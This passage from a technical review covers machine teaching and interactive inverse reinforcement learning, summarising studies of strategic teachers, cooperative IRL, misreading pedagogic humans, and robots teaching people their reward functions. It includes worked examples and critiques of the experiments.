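A learner that picks its own questions can need more of them than a teacher would, because it doesn't know the answers in advance. Mirenzi and Admoni show that when a learner chooses pairs of examples for a teacher to rank, it gains at most one bit per question on average. The best question splits the remaining candidate rewards in half. With eight equally likely rewards, the learner needs three questions, while a teacher who knows the right reward might find a single pair that rules out the other seven. The learner's advantage is that it scores each question against its own beliefs, so its choice doesn't depend on a teacher's possibly outdated estimate of them.

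The teacher can regain some influence through its answers. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019) studies a multi-armed bandit learner, which tries out options ("arms") to find those most likely to give a reward. In the main task, the arms are words, and the learner asks whether a word is relevant to a target that only the teacher knows. An ordinary teacher considers only that word when answering, while a planning teacher also considers which word the learner will ask about next.

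This makes teaching itself an MDP. The state is the history of questions and answers, the action is a yes or a no, and the learner's next question is the transition. The teacher receives more reward when the learner asks about more relevant words. In one example with ten arms in a row, the learner first asks about an arm that gives a reward only 6% of the time. The planning teacher says yes anyway, because this makes the learner more likely to try the best arms next. Unlike the demonstrators in the driving task, this teacher may mislead the learner about one case to help it overall.

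IRL comes in on the learner's side. A learner that knows the teacher is planning can treat the answers as the actions of a planner with an unknown reward parameter θ:

P(answer | history, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(history, answer; θ))

Q is the answer's long-run value to the teacher, and β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better answer. Suppose the teacher always says yes to the better of two unrelated arms and no to the other. A learner that reasons about the teacher can then identify the better arm from one answer about either arm, while a learner that takes answers literally must try both arms several times.

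In simulations with 100 words and 30 questions, a planning teacher helped even a literal learner, and a learner that expected the teacher to plan did better still. Looking three or four questions ahead helped more than looking one ahead, but the computation grows quickly. With 100 arms, there are 100 million possible four-step continuations for each first answer, so the researchers replaced the possible next arms with a weighted average.

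Ten students and researchers then played the teacher for 20 target words, answering 15 questions per word. Each taught two learners without knowing which was which. One learner took the answers literally, while the other allowed for a mixture of literal and planned answers. The second found relevant words faster, and the difference was significant at the 1% level after 12 questions. The experiment doesn't show how far ahead people plan or whether planning made them better teachers.

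### Acting

An optimal driver on a T4 road keeps left whatever the penalty for grass. If the learner could put a stone in the left lane, the driver would have to either hit the stone or cross the grass. With the weights from the driving task, and ignoring discounting, the driver would cross one cell of grass to avoid a stone but not three. The learner could then conclude that a stone is between one and three times as bad as a cell of grass.

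*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner whose policy influences how the expert acts. The learner and the expert share the same reward function, but only the expert knows it. In each episode, the learner commits to a policy, and the expert sees it and responds. By choosing its policy, the learner in effect designs the environment in which it observes the expert.

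Suppose that the expert responds optimally and that the learner sees the whole response. A reward r can explain the response only if

(P_π − P_b) V ≥ 0 for every expert action b, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the two policies, and P_b contains those probabilities if the expert takes action b instead. V lists the value of each state. The inequality means that the expert's own choice leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those b would lead to. Since V is linear in r, the learner can search the possible rewards by linear programming:

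1. Commit to a policy and observe the expert's response.
2. Add the resulting inequalities to those from earlier episodes.
3. Draw a random direction, and find the reward that lies furthest in that direction among those that satisfy every inequality.
4. Compute the best joint policy for that reward, and commit to the learner's half of it in the next episode.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the learner's average regret, the reward lost compared with the best joint policy, converges to zero with probability one. Their proof shows that in each episode the learner either plays optimally or has some chance of eliminating a region of wrong rewards, and that finitely many such regions cover the reward space. They do not give a rate of convergence.

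It also requires that the expert's response can reveal the learner's mistakes. In an example not from the paper, there is a prize of 3 behind a west door and a prize of 1 behind an east door, and the learner can open only one. Whichever door it opens, the expert takes the prize behind it. A learner that believes the larger prize is in the east sees what it expected, so it can't rule out either belief and its regret never disappears. The expert must also break ties at random. If the east room were empty, the expert would be indifferent between entering and staying put, and only staying put would expose the mistake.

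Another theorem shows that, if the learner can create any environment, then for every reward there is an environment in which an optimal response identifies that reward up to scale and an added constant. Such an environment must leave the expert exactly indifferent between some actions, because if every choice were strictly better than its alternatives, a slightly different reward would explain the behaviour equally well. The environment therefore depends on the reward, so the learner needs a guess at the reward before it can choose an environment that checks the guess in one episode.

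The main test was a 7×7 maze with three prizes. The expert steered a cart, and the learner unlocked two doors at each step. Within a few episodes, the learner lost much less reward than one that had seen only the expert's first response. That comparison heavily favours the learner. In a fairer second test, the expert made some mistakes, the learner saw single trajectories, and the baseline kept collecting trajectories in one unchanging maze. The learner that varied the maze still did clearly better. However, planning is harder with an imperfect expert, because there may be no single policy that is best for the learner to commit to from every starting state.

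In many interactions the two sides want different things, like a driver and a pedestrian at a crossing. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the learner's reward and the expert's to differ in any way. Its method has an inner loop that fits the expert's reward to the expert's observed behaviour. An outer loop adjusts the learner's behaviour to increase the learner's own reward, taking into account that this also changes what the inner loop infers.

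Exact gradients for the outer loop take a lot of computation, so the method instead changes all the parameters at once by small random amounts and compares the results. The computation per update then grows linearly with the episode length instead of quadratically. After K updates, the average squared gradient is at most on the order of 1/√K. A small gradient means that small parameter changes would no longer help much, but it doesn't guarantee that the method has found the expert's reward. If the expert's reward is linear, the reward gap between the learned policy and the real expert policy also has a bound, which shrinks like K^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates. The proof treats the inner problem as convex, which the stated assumptions don't ensure for non-linear rewards.

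The table shows the learner's total reward in four tasks. The last column shows results for Kleine Büning and colleagues' method for shared rewards.

| Task | Both rewards known | Bi-level method | Method that assumes a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battle, truly shared reward | 19.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Robot moving around a person | −20.2 | −21.1 | −54.2 |
| Network defence | −17.0 | −17.4 | −21.7 |
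| Hiding a target from an adversary | 5.0 | 4.8 | 7.6 |

The wrong assumption of a shared reward hurt performance both with the person and in network defence. The 7.6 in the last row does not indicate success, because the simulated adversary was also following a wrongly learned reward. The aim was to match the first column, and the bi-level method came within 5% of it in every task.

### Interpreting the teacher's choice

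If a teacher could have shown any of 20 examples and chose one, the other 19 also carry information. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built a learner that uses it. In each round, the learner reports its prediction for every example in a small batch. The teacher picks the one that promises the most progress, using an approximate version of the score from iterative machine teaching. The learner then makes the update

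λ ← λ − ηg − 2βη²(g − ḡ)

The first part is the ordinary gradient step for the chosen example. In the second part, ḡ is an average of the gradients in the batch, weighted by the learner's estimate of how likely the teacher was to pick each example. The learner therefore moves further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the others. A learner with a larger β models the teacher as choosing more reliably, and one with β = 0 is an ordinary learner.

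A one-weight example shows the benefit and the risk. The learner's weight starts at 0, the target is 1, and the batch contains x = 1 and x = 2. With a step size of 0.1, x = 2 helps the learner more. The table shows the weight after one round with β = 5.

| Example shown | Ordinary learner | Teacher-aware learner |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| x = 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Either, with equal probability (average) | 0.25 | 0.24 |

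When a helpful teacher picks x = 2, the teacher-aware learner gets further. If the teacher picks x = 1 for no particular reason, the learner infers that it needs only a small correction and undoes the progress it just made.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a round as an ordinary one if β is large enough, the chosen example is the one the learner would have predicted, and that example points towards the target better than the runner-up does. But as β grows, the learner becomes nearly certain of the teacher's choice, ḡ approaches g, and the extra step shrinks to almost nothing, so the theorem can't account for large gains.

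The experiments showed large gains. In the IRL task, the learner had to infer the reward of each cell on an 8×8 map from single demonstrated actions, and the teacher numbered the cells in a different order from the learner. The teacher-aware learner improved much faster than an ordinary learner with a helpful teacher. An ordinary learner that used the whole batch did no better than one that used a single random example, so the improvement didn't come merely from seeing more examples.

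Larger steps might explain part of this result. All the learners had a step size of 0.001, but β was around 10,000, which makes the multiplier on the extra term 0.02, or 20 times the ordinary step size. The term it multiplies is small when the learner predicts the choice well, so the actual difference in step size is less than 20-fold. Still, an ordinary learner with larger steps would have been a useful comparison.

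Yuan and colleagues also tested human teachers, who saw the learner's current reward map on a 5×5 grid and picked the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner beat the ordinary one on all five maps, though by a smaller margin than with a machine teacher. Reasoning about the teacher did not help when the teacher picked at random.

A learner can also reason about what the teacher believes about it, as Mirenzi and Admoni's robot does when it corrects its teachers. In an example with two features, a teacher's beliefs about the robot's knowledge are two bits out of date. The robot's correction removes the whole gap, while a summary of its average belief removes only 0.68 bits. With human teachers, the robot has to assume that they take in each statement. Participants in the study had to restate every statement in their own words before continuing, but they could answer "not sure".

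### When both sides choose their strategies

In all this work, one side adapts to a fixed model of the other. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead defines a game in which a human and a robot choose their strategies together. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows its parameters. A solution is the pair of strategies that earns the most reward.

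One of their examples shows how this differs from teaching a fixed learner. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, because staples are worth slightly more. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, for a total value of 46.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each. The human's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the total rises to 51.

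The human thus does better by departing from expert behaviour, even with a robot that expects expert behaviour. A teacher who may show only its own optimal policy can't do this. The robot should then change its interpretation too, which a fixed learner never does. The human would choose one of each for any θ between about 0.446 and 0.554, so two staples now imply that θ is below about 0.446, not just below 0.5.

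A machine teacher tries to teach the learner with few examples, while the players in this game teach and learn only as far as it increases their reward. The solution also assumes that the players can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which matters because several pairs of strategies may be equally good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with a hidden state, in which the robot's current belief about θ replaces the whole history. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption of a perfectly rational human. In the larger games they could then solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

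### Misreading the teacher

People may not behave as such a solution assumes. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens if a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. Suppose a robot must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, and initially gives each answer equal probability. If it is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere uses the grass half the time, while a person who is teaching always uses it to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone stay on the pavement. If it interprets this literally, assuming the person is just walking somewhere, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third, but if it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden.

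Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both sides share the same payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot interprets literally.
3. The person acts literally, and the robot interprets literally.
4. The person acts literally, and the robot expects teaching.

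The proof ranks four pairings of a robot and a person. With a person who teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a literal robot, because it responds optimally to the teaching. A literal robot does at least as well with a person who teaches as with a literal person, because the teaching is meant to help a literal robot. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it responds optimally to a literal person. A robot that can't tell which kind of person it faces therefore risks more by expecting teaching.

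Data from 60 people strengthened the case for literal interpretation. The participants crossed grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised, and some knew that a learner would study their route. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the penalised colours slightly more often than the robot that interpreted routes as teaching, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach behaved more like the teaching model than the literal one. But the literal robot did worse when Milli and Dragan simulated that mix, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

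Peltola and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations, where a learner that expected planned answers did badly with a literal teacher. Their mixture of the two models removed the problem and also worked well with people. A mixture did not help Milli and Dragan's robot, perhaps because the tasks differed. People who answered questions or picked arrows only had to help the learner, while those who crossed the grids also earned points for their own route, which gave them a reason to act literally.

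A better model of people won't necessarily fix this, because a model of the teacher can predict people's demonstrations well and still lead the learner to the wrong reward. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observations in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet is worse at inferring the hidden causes. It gives the correct set of causes a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model (after correcting a misprinted exponent in the paper).

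## People as the learners

People readily adapt their teaching to the learner. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of these, teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing in response to a robot that was following a script and learning nothing, so such behaviour does not show that the learner benefits.

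Researchers have to test adaptive teaching on people to find out whether people benefit from it. Tutoring motivates much of the work on machine teaching, and a human student is a true black box, with no weights to read and no known step size. Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University ran the main experiments with demonstrations. They study how robots can teach people the robots' reward functions so that people can predict the robots' behavior.

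In a typical task, a robot delivers a package across a grid. Its reward is -1 for each action, -3 for crossing mud and +3.5 for recharging the battery. Participants know which features affect the reward but not by how much. They watch the robot take optimal routes on several maps, then draw the route they think it would take on six new ones. Coloured shapes stand in for the mud and the charger, so that participants can't rely on what they already know about either. The researchers use demonstrations instead of telling participants the reward weights because, they argue, people find it hard to turn a list of numbers into behaviour.

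### When more information doesn't help

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with SCOT, the set-cover method of Brown and Niekum. They modelled a person as an ideal IRL learner who keeps every half-space that the demonstrations imply. A demonstration gives such a learner more information when it is optimal under a smaller region of weights.

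In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per task, with low, medium or maximum information. SCOT supplied the maximum-information sets. An ideal learner would have done best with these, but people predicted 61% of the routes correctly after seeing them, compared with 65% after the medium sets and 67% after the low ones, though the differences were not significant. People also tended to rate the sets with more information as less informative.

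The second study gave 108 people five demonstrations per task. One group saw them from least to most informative, another saw the same ones in reverse order, and a third saw only highly informative ones. Overall, the three groups did equally well. On the hardest tests, the third group got 46% right and the first group 34%, a difference of borderline significance.

People also did better on the hardest tests when the maps had little clutter and changed little from one demonstration to the next. They got 45% of these tests right, compared with 31% when the maps were cluttered and varied. Across all tests, the effect was not significant. An ideal IRL learner would ignore clutter, so modeling people as ideal IRL learners leaves out something that affects them.

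The size of the region was more useful for predicting which tests people would find hard. If few rewards lead to the correct route, a person needs a precise idea of the reward to predict that route. Across both studies, participants got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

### Modelling what a person expects

An ideal IRL learner compares the robot's route with routes that depart from it by one action and then continue optimally. People probably make different comparisons. Suppose the robot takes two extra actions to avoid some mud. A person may conclude that mud carries a large penalty for the robot and expect it to take four extra actions to avoid mud on the next map. If the robot crosses that mud, the person learns that the penalty for crossing it is no greater than the penalty for four extra actions. A one-action change to the robot's route might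 never produce the detour the person expected.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore modelled the person's expectations. Only the relative size of the weights affects behaviour, so they represented each possible reward as a point on a sphere. The person's beliefs are the region of the sphere that the demonstrations so far have not ruled out. The robot picks each demonstration as follows:

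1. Draw several weight vectors from the region.
2. For each candidate demonstration, work out the route that a person with each of these beliefs would expect.
3. Compare each expected route with the robot's own. Every difference gives a half-space, ⟨w, μ(robot's route) − μ(expected route)⟩ ≥ 0.
4. Show the demonstration whose half-spaces shrink the region the most, then update the region.

In this method, the robot never observes the person. It updates the region as though the person had understood every demonstration perfectly, so the teaching sequence is planned rather than adapted to the person.

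The researchers tested the method on 216 people, four of whom they excluded as outliers. Half saw demonstrations chosen by this method and half saw ones chosen using one-action changes. Within each half, some people learned about the features gradually, starting with two at a time. The table shows the share of routes that each group predicted correctly.

| Comparison routes | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
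|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action changes | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Simulated beliefs | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Simulated beliefs | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Overall, modelling learners' beliefs made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues report that it helped on hard tests (44% against 37%) and hurt on easy ones (83% against 90%). But their table shows that the loss on easy tests came entirely from the group that saw all the features at once. The group with simulated beliefs and gradual features did as well as any other on easy tests and best on hard ones, although its lead on hard tests was not significant. This group also reported the most mental effort.

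The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. A robot that can't see its student can't detect that mismatch.

### Adding tests and feedback

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests during the lesson. This required a different model of the person's beliefs, because their answers can contradict the robot's estimate of what they have learned. With strict half-spaces, a demonstration might rule out one set of beliefs and a wrong answer might rule out the rest, leaving none.

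The new model is a particle filter, a large collection of possible beliefs ("particles"), each with a probability. Every demonstration or wrong answer gives a half-space. Let μ be a vector of length 1 pointing into the half-space. The robot multiplies the probability of each belief x by

1 if ⟨μ, x⟩ ≥ 0, and e^(κ⟨μ, x⟩) otherwise

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The constant κ sets how sharply the probability falls on the wrong side.

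For example, suppose the robot estimates that the person is equally likely to believe that driving through mud is as bad as taking 3 actions or as bad as taking 1. (This example uses κ = 5 and is not from the paper.) The robot demonstrates a two-action detour around the mud, which makes sense only if mud is at least as bad as 2 actions. The probability that the person believes mud is only as bad as 1 action falls from 50% to 17%. If the person then drives through mud in a test when a two-action detour would have avoided it, the same calculation in reverse raises that probability to 29%. The robot still estimates that the person probably understood, but with less confidence. If conflicting evidence makes every belief improbable, the robot resets the filter.

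A lesson starts with demonstrations about one aspect of the reward, such as the penalty for crossing mud, followed by a test. If the person gets the test wrong, the robot shows the correct route, gives a remedial demonstration aimed at the mistake, and tests again. To choose that demonstration, it samples a range of beliefs from the particles and predicts what the person would expect under each, much as in the 2022 method. If the person fails again, the robot gives only tests and corrections until the person succeeds.

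The user study had 204 participants after two exclusions, with 68 in each of three groups. Regret here compares the route a person predicted with the best route.

| Group | What the lesson contained | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Demonstrations planned in advance | 0.42 |
| Partial | Demonstrations, tests and correct answers | 0.29 |
| Full | The same, plus remedial demonstrations and tests | 0.24 |

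Full teaching reduced regret by 43% compared with open teaching, a significant difference, although all three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests. The effect is modest, as the type of teaching explains about 3.5% of the variation between participants (calculated from the reported test statistic).

Most of the benefit of full teaching over open teaching came in the harder of two tasks, in which the robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. In that task, regret was 0.33 with full teaching and 0.62 with open teaching. In the delivery task, it was about 0.15 and 0.22 respectively, as inferred from the averages.

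This is the most direct evidence that interactive teaching helps people infer a robot's reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the demonstrations. The open group took no tests during the lesson, and taking tests can itself help people learn, which is one reason Lee and colleagues included them. The partial group, whose demonstrations did not adapt, showed 0.13 of the total 0.18 reduction. This split is uncertain because the partial group didn't differ significantly from either other group. A cleaner experiment would give some people the remedial demonstrations and tests that the robot had chosen for someone else.

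People in the full group predicted the robot's behavior better, but all three groups gave similar ratings of their own understanding, their attention and how much each step had helped. In the skateboard task, the partial group rated the teaching as less usable than the open group did. Some people in the partial group wanted more demonstrations, perhaps because the tests had shown them what they didn't know without teaching it.

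### Do people infer a reward?

All these methods assume that people work out the reward behind a demonstration, but people might instead memorise what the robot did and copy it. In their 2021 studies, Lee and colleagues had two people sort the participants' optional comments by type of reasoning. More than half of the comments resembled IRL, such as weighing up whether something was "worth it", and about a sixth described imitation. The share resembling IRL was 32% in the first study, with two or three demonstrations per task, and 68% in the second, with five, so people may need several examples before they start to think about rewards. The instructions probably also encouraged this thinking, because they listed the features that earned rewards and penalties.

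*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) collected explanations more systematically. The study used a version of the closed-loop curriculum but gave all 39 participants the same sequence, so it didn't test adaptive demonstrations. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs. They generally predicted the robot's routes better than the others, but only one to four people used each of the other styles of reasoning. It is also unclear whether thinking about rewards improved their predictions or whether people who understood the task were better able to explain it this way.

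The study mainly tested whether people learn more from mistakes. One group predicted routes, a second also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, then explained and corrected it. The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly on a test a day later, while the first group got slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as better retention, but the differences were far from significant, and only 30 people returned for the second test.

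To find realistic mistakes, Narayan looked at the wrong routes earlier participants drew. On some tests, most wrong answers were the same route. On others, different wrong routes came from one misconception, for example that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two actions. A teacher can therefore prepare for common errors without observing the individual student.

### Evidence from classification

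Experiments in which people learned to classify images give a cleaner comparison of adaptive and fixed teaching. In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) taught people to recognise butterflies, seabed species, leaves and Chinese characters. In each round, the student guessed the class of an image and then saw the right answer. Each lesson had three images per class, or 9 to 15 images in total.

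The teacher's only assumption about how students learn was that they would treat similar images alike. If a student mistook one butterfly for another species, the teacher predicted the same mistake on butterflies that looked similar. It then chose the image that would most reduce the expected errors on the remaining images if the student labelled it correctly.

For comparison, Johns and colleagues used the same rule to plan a fixed sequence, assuming that the student would get every answer right. Students in both groups made guesses and saw the correct answers, so the groups differed only in whether the teacher used the guesses. On the final test, students scored 73% with the adaptive teacher and 64% with the fixed sequence, a highly significant difference. Each combination of method and image set had 25 to 35 participants.

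Random images produced a score of 67%, which was higher than the fixed sequence's score. Adapting beat the fixed sequence by nine points, but that sequence was planned for a student who never makes mistakes. A fixed sequence built around common mistakes, like those Narayan collected, might have done better.

The adaptive teacher did no better than random teaching on leaves. Each class was a genus containing several species that looked different, and students often concentrated on one species. The teacher's model of which images looked alike probably didn't match the students' perception.

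Chen and colleagues tried their rectangle task on people in two studies. The first, with 215 people, found that people prefer small changes to their current guess, as the theory assumes. When people had drawn two rectangles and new evidence also allowed a single one, 89% kept two. The researchers caution that the interface may have encouraged this, because people could drag the edges of their existing rectangles instead of starting again.

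In the second study, 200 people learned from an adaptive teacher, a greedy set-cover teacher or random examples. People needed the fewest examples with the adaptive teacher and the most when examples were random. But when the target had two rectangles, the set-cover teacher was nearly as good, because 12 well-chosen cells are enough to locate both. The adaptive teacher had a large advantage only when people started with two rectangles and had to end up with one. Some of this advantage may have come from its model of people's preferences, which the set-cover teacher lacked. The study left out the fixed teacher with the same model, because its sequence might have been too short for people who didn't behave exactly as the model predicts.

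These results support the general idea that a student's mistakes are worth observing, but the size of the benefit may differ in IRL. When someone mislabels a butterfly, the teacher learns directly what that person thinks the image shows. A wrong route is harder to interpret because it depends on both the person's belief about the reward and their planning. A person who knows the exact penalty for crossing mud may still miscount the steps in a detour. A robot that mistakes this error for a wrong belief about the penalty will give another lesson about mud. But a route can reveal several trade-offs at once, so each test may give the robot more information than a single label would.

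### Teaching without an update rule

The MCE-IRL learner takes a gradient step after each demonstration, which describes many people poorly. Of the 15 participants who left more than one comment in the 2021 studies, about four seemed to switch between reasoning about rewards and other approaches. A fixed step size can't describe someone who memorises one map and reasons about rewards on the next.

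Some teachers don't need to know how the learner updates. BBOXTEACHER, the blackbox rule of Kamalaruban and colleagues, and the difficulty score ratio both choose demonstrations based on the learner's current behaviour, so a teacher could use either with a person. The butterfly experiment shows that a teacher can help people without a theory of how they learn.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because the teacher still has to find out how the person would behave. In the driving simulator, one test took 200 drives, which is far more than people will tolerate. Johns and colleagues tried lessons of more than 40 images with regular tests, and students became bored and frustrated. In the closed-loop study, the median lesson had 11 interactions in the delivery task and 22 in the skateboard task.

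With so few answers, a teacher needs a model to predict how the person would behave in situations it hasn't tested. Johns and colleagues' teacher used similarity between images, and the closed-loop robot used particles. Zayanov and colleagues' teacher sees only one drive per round and fits an MCE-IRL model to it. These models don't have to describe how a person learns, but each can be wrong about what the person currently thinks, as happened with the leaves.

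The blackbox rules also favour demonstrations that differ greatly from what the learner would do. Such demonstrations may confuse people, as the 2022 results on easy tests suggest. Unlike the omniscient teacher, the blackbox rules do not penalise difficult demonstrations. As a rough substitute for that penalty, the closed-loop robot conveys one new constraint at a time and waits for a correct answer before starting the next lesson.
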